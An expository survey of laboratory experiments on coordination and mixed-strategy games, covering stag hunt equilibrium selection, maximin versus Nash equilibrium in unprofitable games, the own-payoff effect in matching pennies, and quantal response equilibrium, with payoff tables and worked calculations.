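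The 90/70 game has the structure of Aumann's example, in which a player who intends to choose Hare has a reason to falsely promise Stag. That reason disappears when Hare always pays 80. Without messages, this difference hardly matters, since play settles on Hare in both games. When Clark and colleagues let subjects talk before choosing, play moved towards Stag, but agreements were fragile in games where players had a strict preference about the other's choice. This fragility follows from Aumann's argument but not from risk dominance alone.

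### The cost of a wrong choice

*Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games* (Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck, 2001) compares three games that differed only in the payoffs from Hare. In all three, Stag paid 45 against Stag and 0 against Hare.

| Hare against Stag | Hare against Hare | Stag's expected advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 40 | 50 × (p − 0.8) |
| 40 | 20 | 25 × (p − 0.8) |
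| 42 | 12 | 15 × (p − 0.8) |

Here p is the probability that the other player chooses Stag. In the first game, Stag yields 45p on average and Hare yields 35p + 40(1 − p), so the difference is 50p − 40. The difference is 25p − 20 in the second game and 15p − 12 in the third. All three differences are zero at p = 0.8, where both choices are worth 36. A player who always best responds to a given belief about p would therefore make the same choice in all three games.

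Battalio and his co-authors call the multipliers 50, 25 and 15 the *optimization premium*. It is the sum of the two deviation losses and measures how quickly the loss from a wrong choice grows as p moves away from the tipping point. If everyone else chooses Hare, a player who chooses Stag loses 40 in the first game, 20 in the second and 12 in the third.

In each game, 64 people in eight groups played 75 rounds with random matching. In the first round, 53% chose Stag in the game with the highest premium, 70% in the middle game and 64% in the game with the lowest. All three shares were below 80%, so Hare was the better reply in every game. But at these shares, Stag earned an average of 13.5 points less than Hare in the highest-premium game and only 2.4 points less in the lowest-premium game. By round 8, the share choosing Stag had fallen to 31% in the highest-premium game and 55% in the middle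 one. In the lowest-premium game it was still 71%, counting another 64 people who played the same game with rescaled payoffs in a later experiment. Over the full 75 rounds, the average across all three games fell to 24%.

The three games also differ in how safe Hare is, which weakens what looks like good evidence that people correct mistakes faster when those mistakes lower their payoffs more. Hare's guaranteed payoff falls from 35 to 20 to 12, and the gap between its two payoffs rises from 5 to 20 to 30. People may have stayed with Stag in the last game because Hare no longer looked very safe.

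Dubois, Willinger and Van Nguyen separated the two explanations in *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games*. Their riskiness ratio is the spread of Hare's payoffs divided by the spread of Stag's. In the games of Battalio and his co-authors, this ratio rises from 0.11 to 0.67 as the premium falls. Dubois and his co-authors reran Battalio's game with the ratio of 0.67 and added two games with a ratio of 0.25, which had the same relative payoffs but different premiums. All three games had a tipping point of 80%, and 192 people played them for 75 rounds.

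Making Hare safer relative to Stag, with the premium held fixed, sharply reduced the share choosing Stag. Raising the premium with the riskiness ratio held fixed did not change that share, but it did make people choose best responses more often and react more strongly to earlier rounds, as in the original experiment. The relative safety of Hare seems to account for much of the difference in how often people chose Stag in the three original games, while the premium seems to affect how closely they follow their experience. Silva's pooled data weakly support this. The riskiness ratio helps to predict choices in the first round but not the last, and the premium has a weak effect near the end.

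### Sixteen stag hunts on one screen

Most early experiments used games with tipping points between two thirds and 80%, which left a large gap in the evidence. Dal Bó and colleagues filled it by showing each of 70 students at Brown University sixteen stag hunts at once. Stag against Stag always paid 90 and Hare against Hare always paid 60, while the other two payoffs varied. In each of 15 rounds, the students played all sixteen games with a new partner. One randomly chosen game from one round determined their pay, at $35 per 100 points.

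The table gives the percentage who chose Stag in the last round. Bold type marks the games in which Stag was risk dominant.

| | Stag pays 40 against Hare | 30 | 20 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hare pays 85 against Stag** | 50 | 21 | 11 | 9 |
| **65** | **84** | 36 | 20 | 10 |
| **45** | **96** | **80** | **40** | 19 |
| **25** | **97** | **96** | **91** | **57** |

Risk dominance predicts choices fairly well here, but Stag being risk dominant is neither necessary nor sufficient for most of a group to choose it. In the game with payoffs of 25 and 10, where Stag was risk dominant, one session ended with more than 90% of people choosing Stag and another with fewer than 20%. Dal Bó and colleagues found that a better predictor was the tipping point, which is how confident a player must be that the other will choose Stag for Stag to be the better choice. People chose Stag more often when the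 tipping point was lower. They also found that the tipping point made little difference among the games in which Hare was risk dominant, but a large difference among the others.

First-round choices help to explain the final ones. The share of Stag choices rose in the six games where it started at least 28 percentage points above the tipping point and fell in the other ten. Seven of those ten started below the tipping point, so a fall was expected, but three started above it, by up to 19 points. The share therefore seems to rise only if it starts well above the tipping point. One reason may be that some groups started below the tipping point even when the average across groups was above it.

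In the top left game, half the students still chose Stag in the last round, even though the tipping point was 80%. That was a larger share than in the game with payoffs of 45 and 20, where Stag was risk dominant. Mistakes cost little in the top left game. With half the others choosing Stag, Hare was worth 72.5 points on average and Stag 65, so a student who kept choosing Stag gave up 7.5 points, or about $2.60 if that game determined their pay. A wrong guess cost much more in most of the other games.

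Playing sixteen games together also changed behaviour. Dal Bó and colleagues recruited another 134 people who each played only one game. In the game where Hare paid 65 against Stag and Stag paid 20 against Hare, the share choosing Stag rose to a high level with experience, although Hare was risk dominant. In the sixteen-game version it fell to 20%. To test whether the mental effort of handling many games might explain the difference, they tried single games with five actions instead of two, but people chose much as they had in the simpler single games. The evidence better supported an effect of the surrounding games, because in the first round students chose Stag more often when the neighbouring games on the screen were more favourable to it.

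When Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio changed the payoffs from round to round in *Strategic Similarity and Emergent Conventions* (2000), their subjects coordinated on Stag unusually often. Evidently the payoff matrix alone doesn't determine what people will do, even when they understand it and play for money.

### Does a bigger prize help?

If people followed risk dominance, adding the same amount to both payoffs a player can get when the other player chooses Stag would not change their choices. Ryan Kendall tested two games that differ in this way in *Decomposing coordination failure in stag hunt games* (2022). The payoffs below are measured from Stag's lowest payoff.

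| | Against Stag | Against Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag, small prize** | 14 | 0 |
| **Hare, small prize** | 3 | 13 |
| **Stag, large prize** | 84 | 0 |
| **Hare, large prize** | 73 | 13 |

The deviation losses are 11 and 13 in both games, so the tipping point is 54% and Hare is narrowly risk dominant. The optimization premium is 24 in both. The riskiness ratio is also the same, since the spreads for Hare and Stag are 10 and 14 in the small-prize game and 60 and 84 in the other. But when both players choose Stag rather than Hare, each earns only 1 more in the small-prize game and 71 more in the other.

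Kendall's 128 subjects played for 75 rounds. With the small prize, the share of Stag choices fell from 64% to 50%. With the large prize, it rose from 81% to 88%. The small-prize figure combines four sessions that ended differently. In one, almost everyone ended at Hare, in another everyone ended at Stag, and the other two remained divided.

So the axiom of best-reply invariance, on which risk dominance rests, does not accurately describe behaviour. People may still have been choosing rationally. Someone who expects the larger prize to attract the other player to Stag has a good reason to choose Stag too. With a tipping point of 54%, small changes in belief are enough to change the best response.

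There is some dispute over which feature of the payoffs is responsible. Kendall attributes the difference to what he calls the behavioural component, which compares a player's average payoff when the other chooses Stag with the average when the other chooses Hare. Silva found that this component did not help to predict choices across the ten pooled experiments, while the difference between the two equilibrium payoffs did. Silva's own measure combines that difference with the deviation losses. Scale the payoffs so that Stag pays 1 or 0, let a be Hare's payoff against Hare, and let b be its payoff against Stag. The measure, called relative salience, is

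σ = [e/(e + eᵃ)] ÷ [eᵃ/(eᵃ + e¹⁻ᵇ)].

The first bracket rises with the advantage of the Stag equilibrium over the Hare equilibrium. The second compares the losses from deviating, which are a at Hare and 1 − b at Stag. Kendall's games score 0.97 with the small prize and 1.38 with the large one. In the pooled data, when σ was 0.01 higher, the probability of choosing Stag was 0.44 percentage points higher in the first round and 0.82 points higher in the last. Once σ was included, the tipping point had no significant additional effect.

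The formula fits the data well, but its fixed weights for the two considerations are not derived from how people decide. It is also unreliable when σ is within 5% of 1, where a prediction would be most useful. Groups seem to need a stronger incentive to reach Stag than to reach Hare. Most subjects ended at Hare when σ was below 1, but Stag kept a majority, on average, only when σ was above about 1.15.

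In *To Catch a Stag*, Jagau (2024) avoided the complications of repeated play by giving subjects a list of choices and no feedback. He varied risk dominance and payoff dominance independently, and both had a significant effect. Jagau also asked subjects what they expected others to do. Their beliefs varied considerably, which could explain the reactions to risk dominance and most of the reactions to payoff dominance. Some choices did not maximise expected payoff given the subject's stated belief, which leaves a small role for concern about the other player or for a tendency to assume that others will choose as one does.

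The best current answer to the dispute between payoff dominance and risk dominance is probably that both matter. A high payoff at the Stag equilibrium makes players expect others to choose Stag, and low losses from a wrong guess make Stag worth trying even when players are less confident that others will choose it. The two effects can add up, and theorists were wrong to ask which criterion takes priority.

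Even when payoff dominance and risk dominance select the same equilibrium, subjects don't always play it. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* describes a two-by-two game in which one equilibrium was both payoff dominant and risk dominant, but only half the subjects chose the corresponding action. The paper proposes a modified form of risk dominance to explain this.

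### Taste for risk or doubt about the other player

Risk aversion could explain why groups abandon Stag even after a fairly good start. To test this, Dal Bó and colleagues had another 70 students play the same sixteen games for lottery tickets instead of money. In the first round, these students' choices differed significantly from those of the students paid in money in three of the games, but by the last round there was no significant difference in any game. Kirchkamp, Oechssler and Sofianos (2021) added to the doubts about this procedure by reporting that lottery tickets do not make people risk neutral in two standard tasks for measuring risk attitudes.

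Another approach is to measure subjects' risk attitudes directly, using lottery choices, and also ask what they expect the other player to do. When experimenters did this, subjects' expectations explained their choices in coordination games, but their risk attitudes didn't. Jagau's results are consistent with this. However, stated beliefs and risk attitudes are hard to separate in practice, because a cautious person may report a more pessimistic belief to justify a cautious choice.

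In *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games* (2009), Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels used certainty equivalents to compare coordination games with an ordinary lottery. A *certainty equivalent* is the sure amount of money that a person considers just as good as an uncertain prospect. The games were played in groups, and the risky option paid only if enough members chose it. People who were more averse to risk in the lottery also tended to be more cautious in the games, so risk attitudes may have some influence on play, at least in groups.

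Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues refined this method for two-by-two games, including a stag hunt. They measured the sure amount of money a person would want instead of playing the game, and compared it with the amount for a lottery with the same possible payoffs and known probabilities. Suppose someone values an 80% chance of 9 at 6.50 when a computer makes the draw, but at only 6 when the same chance depends on another person. The 6.50 is below the average payoff of 7.20, which indicates risk aversion. The further drop of 0.50 indicates a dislike of depending on someone else. Measuring these attitudes separately is useful because a person could easily have one without the other.

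Willingness to choose Stag is to some extent a stable trait. In *Coordination and Cooperation*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2025) found that people who chose Stag in a stag hunt were significantly more likely to cooperate in indefinitely repeated games. Earlier researchers had found few personal characteristics that predict this kind of cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest that some people are less sensitive to uncertainty about what others will do.

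In an experiment for *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2026), subjects played seven stag hunts with random partners and no feedback before playing a more complicated game. In each stag hunt, Hare guaranteed a fixed payoff. The experimenters scored each subject by how strongly their choices responded to the attractiveness of Stag. This treats people as differing in their responsiveness to payoffs as well as in their overall caution, which seems sensible given how differently similar groups behave.

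### When a choice can lose money

In all the games so far, players at worst earned little or nothing. Gérard Cachon and Colin Camerer suggested in *Loss-Avoidance and Forward Induction in Experimental Coordination Games* (1996) that the possibility of losing money might help people coordinate. People may avoid an action that can only lose money and expect others to avoid it too, which Cachon and Camerer called *loss avoidance*. Unlike loss aversion, it can work entirely through expectations about what others will do.

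Cachon and Camerer tested the idea in games with more players and more choices. In a game where payoffs depended on the group's median choice, the prospect of a loss helped people start coordinating on better equilibria. In a game where payoffs depended on the lowest choice in the group, it did not help unless people could also decline to play. With that option, players can infer that anyone who chooses to play presumably expects to make money. Cachon and Camerer conjectured that losses could also make people prefer Stag in a two-person stag hunt.

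Rydval and Ortmann, in *Loss Avoidance as Selection Principle*, tested this with 177 students in Prague. Each student made one choice in each game, without feedback. The amounts are in Czech koruna, and 30 koruna were worth about a dollar at the time.

| Game | Stag pays | Hare always pays | Tipping point | Chose Stag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 or 10 | 30 | 29% | 79.6% |
| 2 | 80 or 10 | 50 | 57% | 48.0% |
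| 3 | 20 or −50 | −10 | 57% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 240 or 30 | 150 | 57% | 47.5% |
| 5 | 60 or −150 | −30 | 57% | 47.5% |

Game 3 is Game 2 with 60 subtracted from every payoff, Game 4 is Game 2 with every payoff tripled, and Game 5 is Game 4 with 180 subtracted from every payoff. These changes don't affect either form of dominance, but in Game 3 choosing Hare guarantees a loss, and only Stag offers a chance of a gain.

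The share of students choosing Stag was about 10 percentage points higher in Game 3 than in Game 2. Between the two games, 19% of students switched from Hare to Stag, 9% switched the other way, and more than 70% made the same choice in both. Tripling the gains in Game 4 made essentially no difference, so students showed no sign of becoming more risk averse over this modest range of stakes.

Loss avoidance should also have raised the share of Stag in Game 5, but that share was the same as in Game 4. Rydval and Ortmann suggest that the possible loss of 150 koruna put people off Stag and cancelled the appeal of avoiding the certain loss from Hare. This is plausible, and they had raised the possibility in advance, but it means that loss avoidance and loss aversion together could fit almost any result. The losses were also rather mild. Only about 15% of the pairs received payment for their choices,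 and a participation fee of 100 or 200 koruna cushioned any loss.

In *Payoff levels, loss avoidance, and equilibrium selection in the Stag Hunt*, Feltovich, Iwasaki and Oda had subjects play three versions of a stag hunt that differed only by a constant added to every payoff. Choices differed little between versions in the first round, but the differences grew as subjects kept playing. Where the differences were significant, subjects were more likely to avoid Hare if it brought a certain loss, and more likely to avoid Stag if it could bring a loss while Hare guaranteed a gain.

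## Guaranteed payoffs and mixed equilibria

Stag hunts are hard to predict because they have more than one equilibrium. Matching pennies and many games like it have only one, in which both players randomize, but several leading game theorists have doubted that sensible people would play it. In many of these games, a player can guarantee the same average payoff as in equilibrium, whatever the other player does.

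### Guarantees from randomizing

The security level is the highest payoff a player can guarantee with a single action. A player who randomizes can often guarantee more on average. In matching pennies, either action alone guarantees 0, but a player who flips a coin wins half the time whatever the other player does, for an average of 1/2. A *maximin strategy* is one with the highest guaranteed average, and a player can work it out from their own payoffs alone.

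The equilibrium strategy instead depends on the other player's payoffs, because its probabilities have to leave the other player indifferent. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, the equilibrium strategy is also the one that guarantees a payoff. If Column earns the same average from Left and Right, Row must also earn the same average against both, so Row is guaranteed that average whatever Column does. In other games the two strategies usually differ.

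Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler considered a game of this kind in *Some thoughts on the minimax principle* (1972). Ismail (2014), in *Maximin equilibrium*, gives a version that he describes as strategically equivalent to theirs:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 5, 1 | 1, 5 |
| **Down** | 1, 13 | 5, 1 |

Let p be the probability of Up and q the probability of Left. Column expects 13 − 12p from Left and 1 + 4p from Right, which are equal at p = 3/4. Row is indifferent at q = 1/2. In equilibrium, Row therefore chooses Up three quarters of the time and Column chooses Left half the time, with expected payoffs of 3 for Row and 4 for Column.

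Row's maximin strategy maximizes the smaller of Row's average payoffs against Left, 1 + 4p, and against Right, 5 − 4p. The smaller payoff is largest when the two are equal, at p = 1/2, where Row averages 3 against either choice. Similarly, Column can guarantee an average of 4 by choosing Left a quarter of the time. These guarantees equal the equilibrium payoffs, but to get them both players have to use probabilities that differ from their equilibrium ones.

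The maximin strategy guarantees Row an average of 3 by fixing the chance of getting 5 at one half, whatever Column does. Row still gets either 5 or 1 in each round, so the payoff isn't safe in the ordinary sense. Risk aversion doesn't affect Row's choice in this game, because with only two possible payoffs, every Row player wants the best chance of getting 5.

### Why the two payoffs are equal

Suppose Row has a strategy that yields an average of g against both Left and Right. In a completely mixed equilibrium, Column's strategy gives Row some average v from both Up and Down. If Row's strategy meets Column's, Row's average must be g, because Row's strategy yields g against anything. It must also be v, because Column's strategy gives Row v whatever Row does. So g = v. If Row's payoffs are a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, both equal

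(ad − bc)/(a + d − b − c).

This works only if Row's own payoffs have no *saddle point*, a cell that is the lowest in its row and the highest in its column. If they have one, a single action gives Row the best guarantee, and the equilibrium may pay more. In the game of Goeree and colleagues, Row's safe action pays 200 or 160 and the risky one 370 or 10, so the 160 is a saddle point. Row can guarantee only 160, while the equilibrium pays 178.75 on average, so a player who gives up the guarantee in this game has some prospect of earning more.

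Adding a constant to Row's payoffs in one column can create a saddle point without changing any best response. The table shows the effect of doing this in the Right column of Ismail's game.

| Added in the Right column | Up in equilibrium | Up under maximin | Equilibrium pays Row | Row can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 50% | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 75% | 100% | 5 | 5 |
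| 8 | 75% | 100% | 7 | 5 |

An experimenter can therefore change the maximin strategy without changing the equilibrium. With 2 added, the two predictions for Row coincide, so the game can't distinguish them. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) prove in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* that, for any equilibrium of any finite two-player game, adding constants like these can produce a game in which maximin guarantees both players their original payoffs from that equilibrium.

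Harsanyi called a game *unprofitable* if its equilibrium gives each player no more than a maximin strategy guarantees. In *The unprofitability of mixed-strategy equilibria in two-person games*, Holler (1990) studied when two-by-two games have this property and called the result a second folk theorem. A folk theorem is a result that circulates among theorists before anyone publishes it. Pruzhansky (2011), in *Some interesting properties of maximin strategies*, extended the analysis to completely mixed games with more actions.

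### The case for maximin

The case against playing the equilibrium strategy has four premises, here applied to Row in Ismail's game:

1. In equilibrium, Row averages 3.
2. Choosing Up half the time gives Row an average of 3 whatever Column does.
3. Choosing Up three quarters of the time, as in equilibrium, gives Row 4 if Column always chooses Left but only 2 if Column always chooses Right.
4. Row can't be certain what Column will do.

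So the equilibrium strategy exposes Row to Column's choices, and even if Column plays the equilibrium, Row earns no more than maximin guarantees. Aumann concludes in *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value* (1985) that "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies". Harsanyi had gone further in the 1960s and argued that rational players should use maximin in unprofitable games. In one of his examples, which Hargreaves Heap and Seven work through, Row's equilibrium strategy averages 1.5 if Column also plays the equilibrium but could average as little as 0.4 otherwise, while maximin guarantees 1.5.

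Aumann and Maschler were more hesitant. According to Ismail, maximin seemed preferable to them, but they did not know what to recommend. They did not favor caution in general, since they wrote their paper to cast doubt on the minimax solution even in some zero-sum games. Harsanyi did not maintain his position in his later work with Selten, since their theory has to select the equilibrium whenever a game has only one.

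All four premises are true, but the third is also a reason to hope for more than 3. A Row player who expects Column to favour Left would do better with the equilibrium strategy than with maximin, and better still by always choosing Up. The argument therefore works only if Row has some reason to give more weight to the bad possibility than to the good one.

### Maximin strategies are not best responses

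The main objection to maximin is that if both players expect each other to use it, each has a reason to do something else. If Column chooses Left a quarter of the time, Row averages 4 from Down and 2 from Up, so Row should always choose Down. If Row chooses Up half the time, Column averages 7 from Left and 3 from Right, so Column should always choose Left.

Row still averages 3 if Column works out the strategy and always chooses Left, so maximin remains safe. However, Row gives up the chance to exploit Column in return. That seems reasonable for someone who plays a stranger once, but it is harder to understand over 200 rounds, when Row would have plenty of time to notice that Down pays twice as much as Up.

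We can check the danger of the equilibrium strategy by writing out the average payoffs:

Row: 3 + 8(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2)

Column: 4 − 16(p − 3/4)(q − 1/4)

These give the following averages when each player uses either the equilibrium strategy or maximin.

| | Column plays equilibrium | Column plays maximin |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays equilibrium** | 3, 4 | 2.5, 4 |
| **Row plays maximin** | 3, 5 | 3, 4 |

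If Column plays maximin, Row's equilibrium strategy earns 2.5 instead of 3, as Aumann's argument suggests. But if Row plays maximin, Column's equilibrium strategy earns 5 instead of 4. The results differ because the 8 and the 16 have opposite signs. The corresponding numbers have opposite signs in every completely mixed two-by-two game, because one player wants to match and the other doesn't. So wherever both players' maximin strategies leave them indifferent to the other's choice and differ from their equilibrium strategies, playing the equilibrium strategy against the other's maximin strategy loses for one player and gains for the other. The argument for maximin is weaker for the player who gains, since that player could lose only if the other didn't play maximin.

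Ismail instead objects that maximin players guard against absurd threats. He adds a third action, called "trick", to the game. Anyone who chooses it gets 0, and an opponent who chooses one of the original actions gets slightly less than 0. The original actions no longer guarantee even 0, so under maximin both players choose "trick" and get 0. Yet if the players had been averaging 3 and 4 in the old equilibrium, neither would gain by switching to "trick", so it remains an equilibrium. Ismail proposes guarding only against changes that would benefit the other player, which keeps some of the caution of maximin without treating the opponent as an enemy.

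In larger games the case for maximin can be stronger. Hargreaves Heap and Seven construct a three-by-three game in which two maximin players average 6.125 each, while two equilibrium players average 5.75. Maximin guarantees only 5.5 in that game, but a player who uses it averages more when the other player does too. Hargreaves Heap and Seven also prove that in a two-by-two game, two maximin players never both do better than in every equilibrium.

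### What people do in unprofitable games

Morgan and Sefton (2002), in *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games*, tested whether people play the equilibrium or maximin in two games with three actions per player. The games differed in how risky the equilibrium strategy was, and this affected the relative success of the two predictions. Neither accounted for more than 53% of choices in either game, and players did not settle on either one with experience. Morgan and Sefton concluded that theorists were right to find the equilibrium implausible but wrong to expect people to play maximin instead.

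With three actions, however, people may miss both solutions simply because the game is complicated. Shachat and Swarthout (2008), in *How do people play against Nash opponents in games*, used a two-by-two game in which anyone can see the guarantee:

| | Gamble | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Gamble** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Safe** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

In equilibrium, each player gambles half the time and earns an average of 1 point, the same amount that Safe guarantees. Thirty students played this game for 200 rounds, at 10 cents a point. They played in pairs for the first 23 rounds. Then, without telling them, Shachat and Swarthout replaced each student's opponent with a computer that gambled half the time.

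In the last 100 rounds, students playing Row gambled 46% of the time and those playing Column 28%. Individual rates ranged from 0% to 76%. Six of the 15 Row players and ten of the 15 Column players gambled significantly less than half the time, but five Row players gambled significantly more than half the time.

This is some evidence that guarantees attract people. But against a computer that gambles half the time, the choice is between one point for certain and an even chance of two points or nothing. Someone who dislikes risk would choose Safe even if no other player were involved, so the experiment can't separate a taste for guarantees from ordinary risk aversion. Neither explains the results very well. A consistently risk-averse student who had worked out the odds would choose Safe every time, but only one student did. Row and Column players also faced the same odds and prizes, so the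 payoffs in those later rounds can't explain the gap between 46% and 28%.

Another 30 students played a zero-sum game in which the equilibrium and maximin strategies both required choosing Left two thirds of the time. Row players chose it 59% of the time and Column players 41%. Evidently, people can play far from a mixed equilibrium even when it coincides with maximin.

In *Mixed strategies in an unprofitable game*, Noussair and Willinger (2011) let subjects choose their probabilities directly, which removed one possible source of confusion. In their two-by-two game, the chosen probabilities and the resulting actions were still far from both the equilibrium and maximin. Quantal response equilibrium predicted the average choices well.

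Friedman and Zhao (2021) report the least favourable result for maximin in *When are mixed equilibria relevant?*. They used two games in which the equilibrium and maximin required different probabilities, and varied how subjects met, whether time ran continuously or in rounds, and whether subjects could choose probabilities. The equilibrium predicted play better than maximin in every version. It did relatively well when each subject's payoff was an average against the whole opposing group, which removes much of the luck from the feedback. When subjects met in random pairs, the assumption that they chose all actions equally often usually predicted play better than the equilibrium did.

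A mixed maximin strategy is hard to calculate, and its guarantee is hard to notice during play because it is only an average. In Shachat and Swarthout's game, a single action guarantees a payoff and players can see this at a glance, which may be why it attracted more of them. If so, a theory of safe choices should be based on what a single action guarantees, as Selten and Chmura do when they use the pure-strategy security level as their reference point.

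## Noisy best response and the pull of a player's own payoffs

In the Nash equilibrium of a completely mixed two-by-two game, Row's probabilities depend only on Column's payoffs. An experimenter can therefore multiply one of Row's payoffs from Up by nine without changing how often Row chooses Up in equilibrium. Real players, however, choose Up more often when one of its payoffs rises. Goeree and colleagues describe this *own-payoff effect* as the most common departure from Nash equilibrium in matching pennies games.

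### A payoff that shouldn't matter

Ochs (1995), in *Games with unique, mixed strategy equilibria*, tested the prediction with three versions of matching pennies that differ only in the payoff X.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | X, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Down** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Let p be the probability of Up and q the probability of Left. Column's expected payoff is 1 − p from Left and p from Right, so Column is indifferent only at p = 1/2, whatever X is. Row's expected payoff is Xq from Up and 1 − q from Down, so Row is indifferent at q = 1/(X + 1). Ochs set X to 1, 4 and 9.

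| X | Up in equilibrium | Left in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 20% |
| 9 | 50% | 10% |

Only Column has to adjust, although Column's payoffs are the same in all three games. It is hard to believe that anyone reasons this way, but it makes some sense that a population could settle at this equilibrium. Suppose X rises and many Row players switch to Up. Right then pays Column players more than Left, so they move to Right, and the large prize becomes rarer. Up remains better for Row players until the share of Left falls to 1/(X + 1), and Right remains better for Column players until the share of Up returns to 50%. If the process settles, it must settle at the equilibrium.

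### What people did

Sixteen people played each of Ochs's games. They kept the same role for more than 50 rounds, were paired at random each round, and earned lottery tickets instead of money. They could choose either action or a mixture of the two. With X = 1, both sides chose each action about half the time, as predicted, but Up became more common as X rose. In the game with X = 4, Row players chose Up 53% of the time in the first 16 rounds, 57% in the next 16 and 61% in the 16 after that. The departure from 50% grew for most of the session, so inexperience is a poor explanation for it.

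Richard McKelvey, Thomas Palfrey and Roberto Weber published a larger experiment with the same kind of matrix in 2000. Groups of 12 people at Caltech played 50 rounds of a game with random matching. The table gives the payoffs in cents and the results averaged over sessions. Row wins a prize when the players choose Up and Left or Down and Right, and Column wins in the other two cells.

| Game | Row's prizes | Column's prize | Left in equilibrium | Observed Left | Observed Up |
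|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 or 10 | 10 | 10% | 23% | 64% |
| B | 90 or 10 | 40 | 10% | 25% | 63% |
| C | 360 or 40 | 40 | 10% | 26% | 59% |
| D | 40 or 10 | 10 | 20% | 33% | 55% |

The equilibrium frequency of Up is 50% in all four games, and Row players exceeded it in 15 of the 16 sessions. Games A and D differ only in Row's larger prize. Cutting that prize from 90 cents to 40 lowered the frequency of Up by about nine percentage points. This estimate is rough because Game D had only two sessions, which ended at 46% and 64%. Column players moved in the direction that Nash equilibrium predicts, but chose Left considerably more often than it predicts.

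The most dramatic results come from games people played only once. In *Ten Little Treasures*, Goeree and Holt used a matching pennies game in which Row earned 80 cents for a match and 40 for a mismatch, while Column earned the reverse. They then changed only Row's payoff for Up against Left, first to 320 cents and then to 44.

| Row's payoff at Up, Left | Up in equilibrium | Chose Up | Left in equilibrium | Chose Left |
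|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

The equilibrium predicts both players' choices almost perfectly in the symmetric game, but in the other two games it is badly wrong about Row and quite accurate about Column. Its success in the symmetric game therefore looks like a coincidence, because people with no idea what to expect would also split evenly when neither action looks better.

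Most Row players chose the action that earned more on average. In the 320-cent game, where 16% of Column players chose Left, Up earned about 85 cents on average and Down 74. In the 44-cent game, Down earned 48 cents and Up 43. Given how the Column players behaved, Row players who stuck to the equilibrium mixture would have earned less, so one can't dismiss the own-payoff effect as a failure to understand the game.

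### Moving away from security

In the 320-cent game, Up is the risky choice because it pays 320 or 40, while Down pays 40 or 80. In the 44-cent game, Up pays only 44 or 40, so Down is the risky choice. Nearly all row players made the risky choice in each game. A preference for the action with the higher guaranteed payoff can't explain this, because both actions guarantee 40 cents.

Maximin, which randomizes to get the highest guaranteed average payoff, doesn't explain it either. If Row chooses Up with probability p in the 320-cent game, Row averages 40 + 280p against Left and 80 − 40p against Right. The smaller of the two is highest at p = 1/8, where both equal 75 cents, so maximin prescribes Up 12.5% of the time, but 96% of Row players chose it. In the 44-cent game, maximin prescribes Up 91% of the time, but 8% chose it. As the prize for Up rises, a cautious player can choose Up less often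 and still be protected against Left, whereas the observed players chose it more often. The same holds in Ochs's games, where the maximin probability of Up is 1/(X + 1) and falls from 50% to 10% as X rises from 1 to 9.

People may still care about safety, because the risky choice in the 320-cent game offers a much larger prize and its worst payoff is no lower than the other action's. But a theory of safe choices needs to explain why a large enough prize draws people to the risky action, and a taste for guaranteed payoffs can't explain that.

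A very simple rule accounts for Row's choices here, which is to treat Left and Right as equally likely and choose the action with the higher expected payoff. Up then yields 180 cents and Down 60 in the 320-cent game, while Up yields 42 and Down 60 in the 44-cent game. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) builds a similar comparison into a theory of noisy choice, in which an action gets extra attention if its payoffs add up to more than those of the alternative. Up is therefore focal for Row in the 320-cent game and Down in the 44-cent game. Neither action is focal for Column, whose payoffs add up to the same amount for both. Yet Column players chose Left only 16% of the time in the 320-cent game, presumably because many of them worked out what Row would do, and the rule does not explain this.

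### Mistakes that depend on their cost

Quantal response equilibrium offers an explanation that includes both players' reasoning. The idea comes from the psychology of perception. People judging which of two lights is brighter rarely get it wrong when the difference is large, but do little better than chance when it is tiny. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, replaced brightness with expected payoff. Unlike brightness, the expected payoff of an action depends on the other player's choices, which are noisy too.

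Formally, a player adds a random shock to the expected payoff of each action and picks the action with the higher total. The shock can represent a slip in calculation, or some motive that the experimenter hasn't modelled. If the shocks are independent draws from a particular bell-like distribution, called the extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities take the *logit* form. For Ochs's game the two equations are

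p = e^(Xq/μ) ÷ [e^(Xq/μ) + e^((1−q)/μ)]

q = e^((1−p)/μ) ÷ [e^((1−p)/μ) + e^(p/μ)].

The first gives Row's probability of Up for any behaviour by Column, and the second gives Column's probability of Left for any behaviour by Row. Equilibrium requires both to hold at once. Taking logarithms of the odds makes them easier to use:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = [(X + 1)q − 1]/μ

ln(q/(1 − q)) = (1 − 2p)/μ.

As in the equation for the stag hunt, the right side is the payoff difference between the two actions, divided by μ. When μ is small, even a slight difference makes one action nearly certain.

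Take X = 9 and μ = 0.5. If Row chose Up half the time, Column would choose Left half the time, and Up would then pay 4.5 against 0.5 for Down. Row would choose Up almost always, so this isn't an equilibrium. Suppose instead that Row chooses Up 86% of the time. Left is then worth 0.14 and Right 0.86, and the second equation gives Left a probability of 19%. Against that, Up is worth 1.72 and Down 0.81, and the first equation gives 86%, so the two responses agree. Repeating the exercise with μ = 0.2 gives 70% Up and 12% Left. The full range looks like this:

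| μ | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 68% | 48% |
| 1 | 89% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 70% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 55% | 10% |
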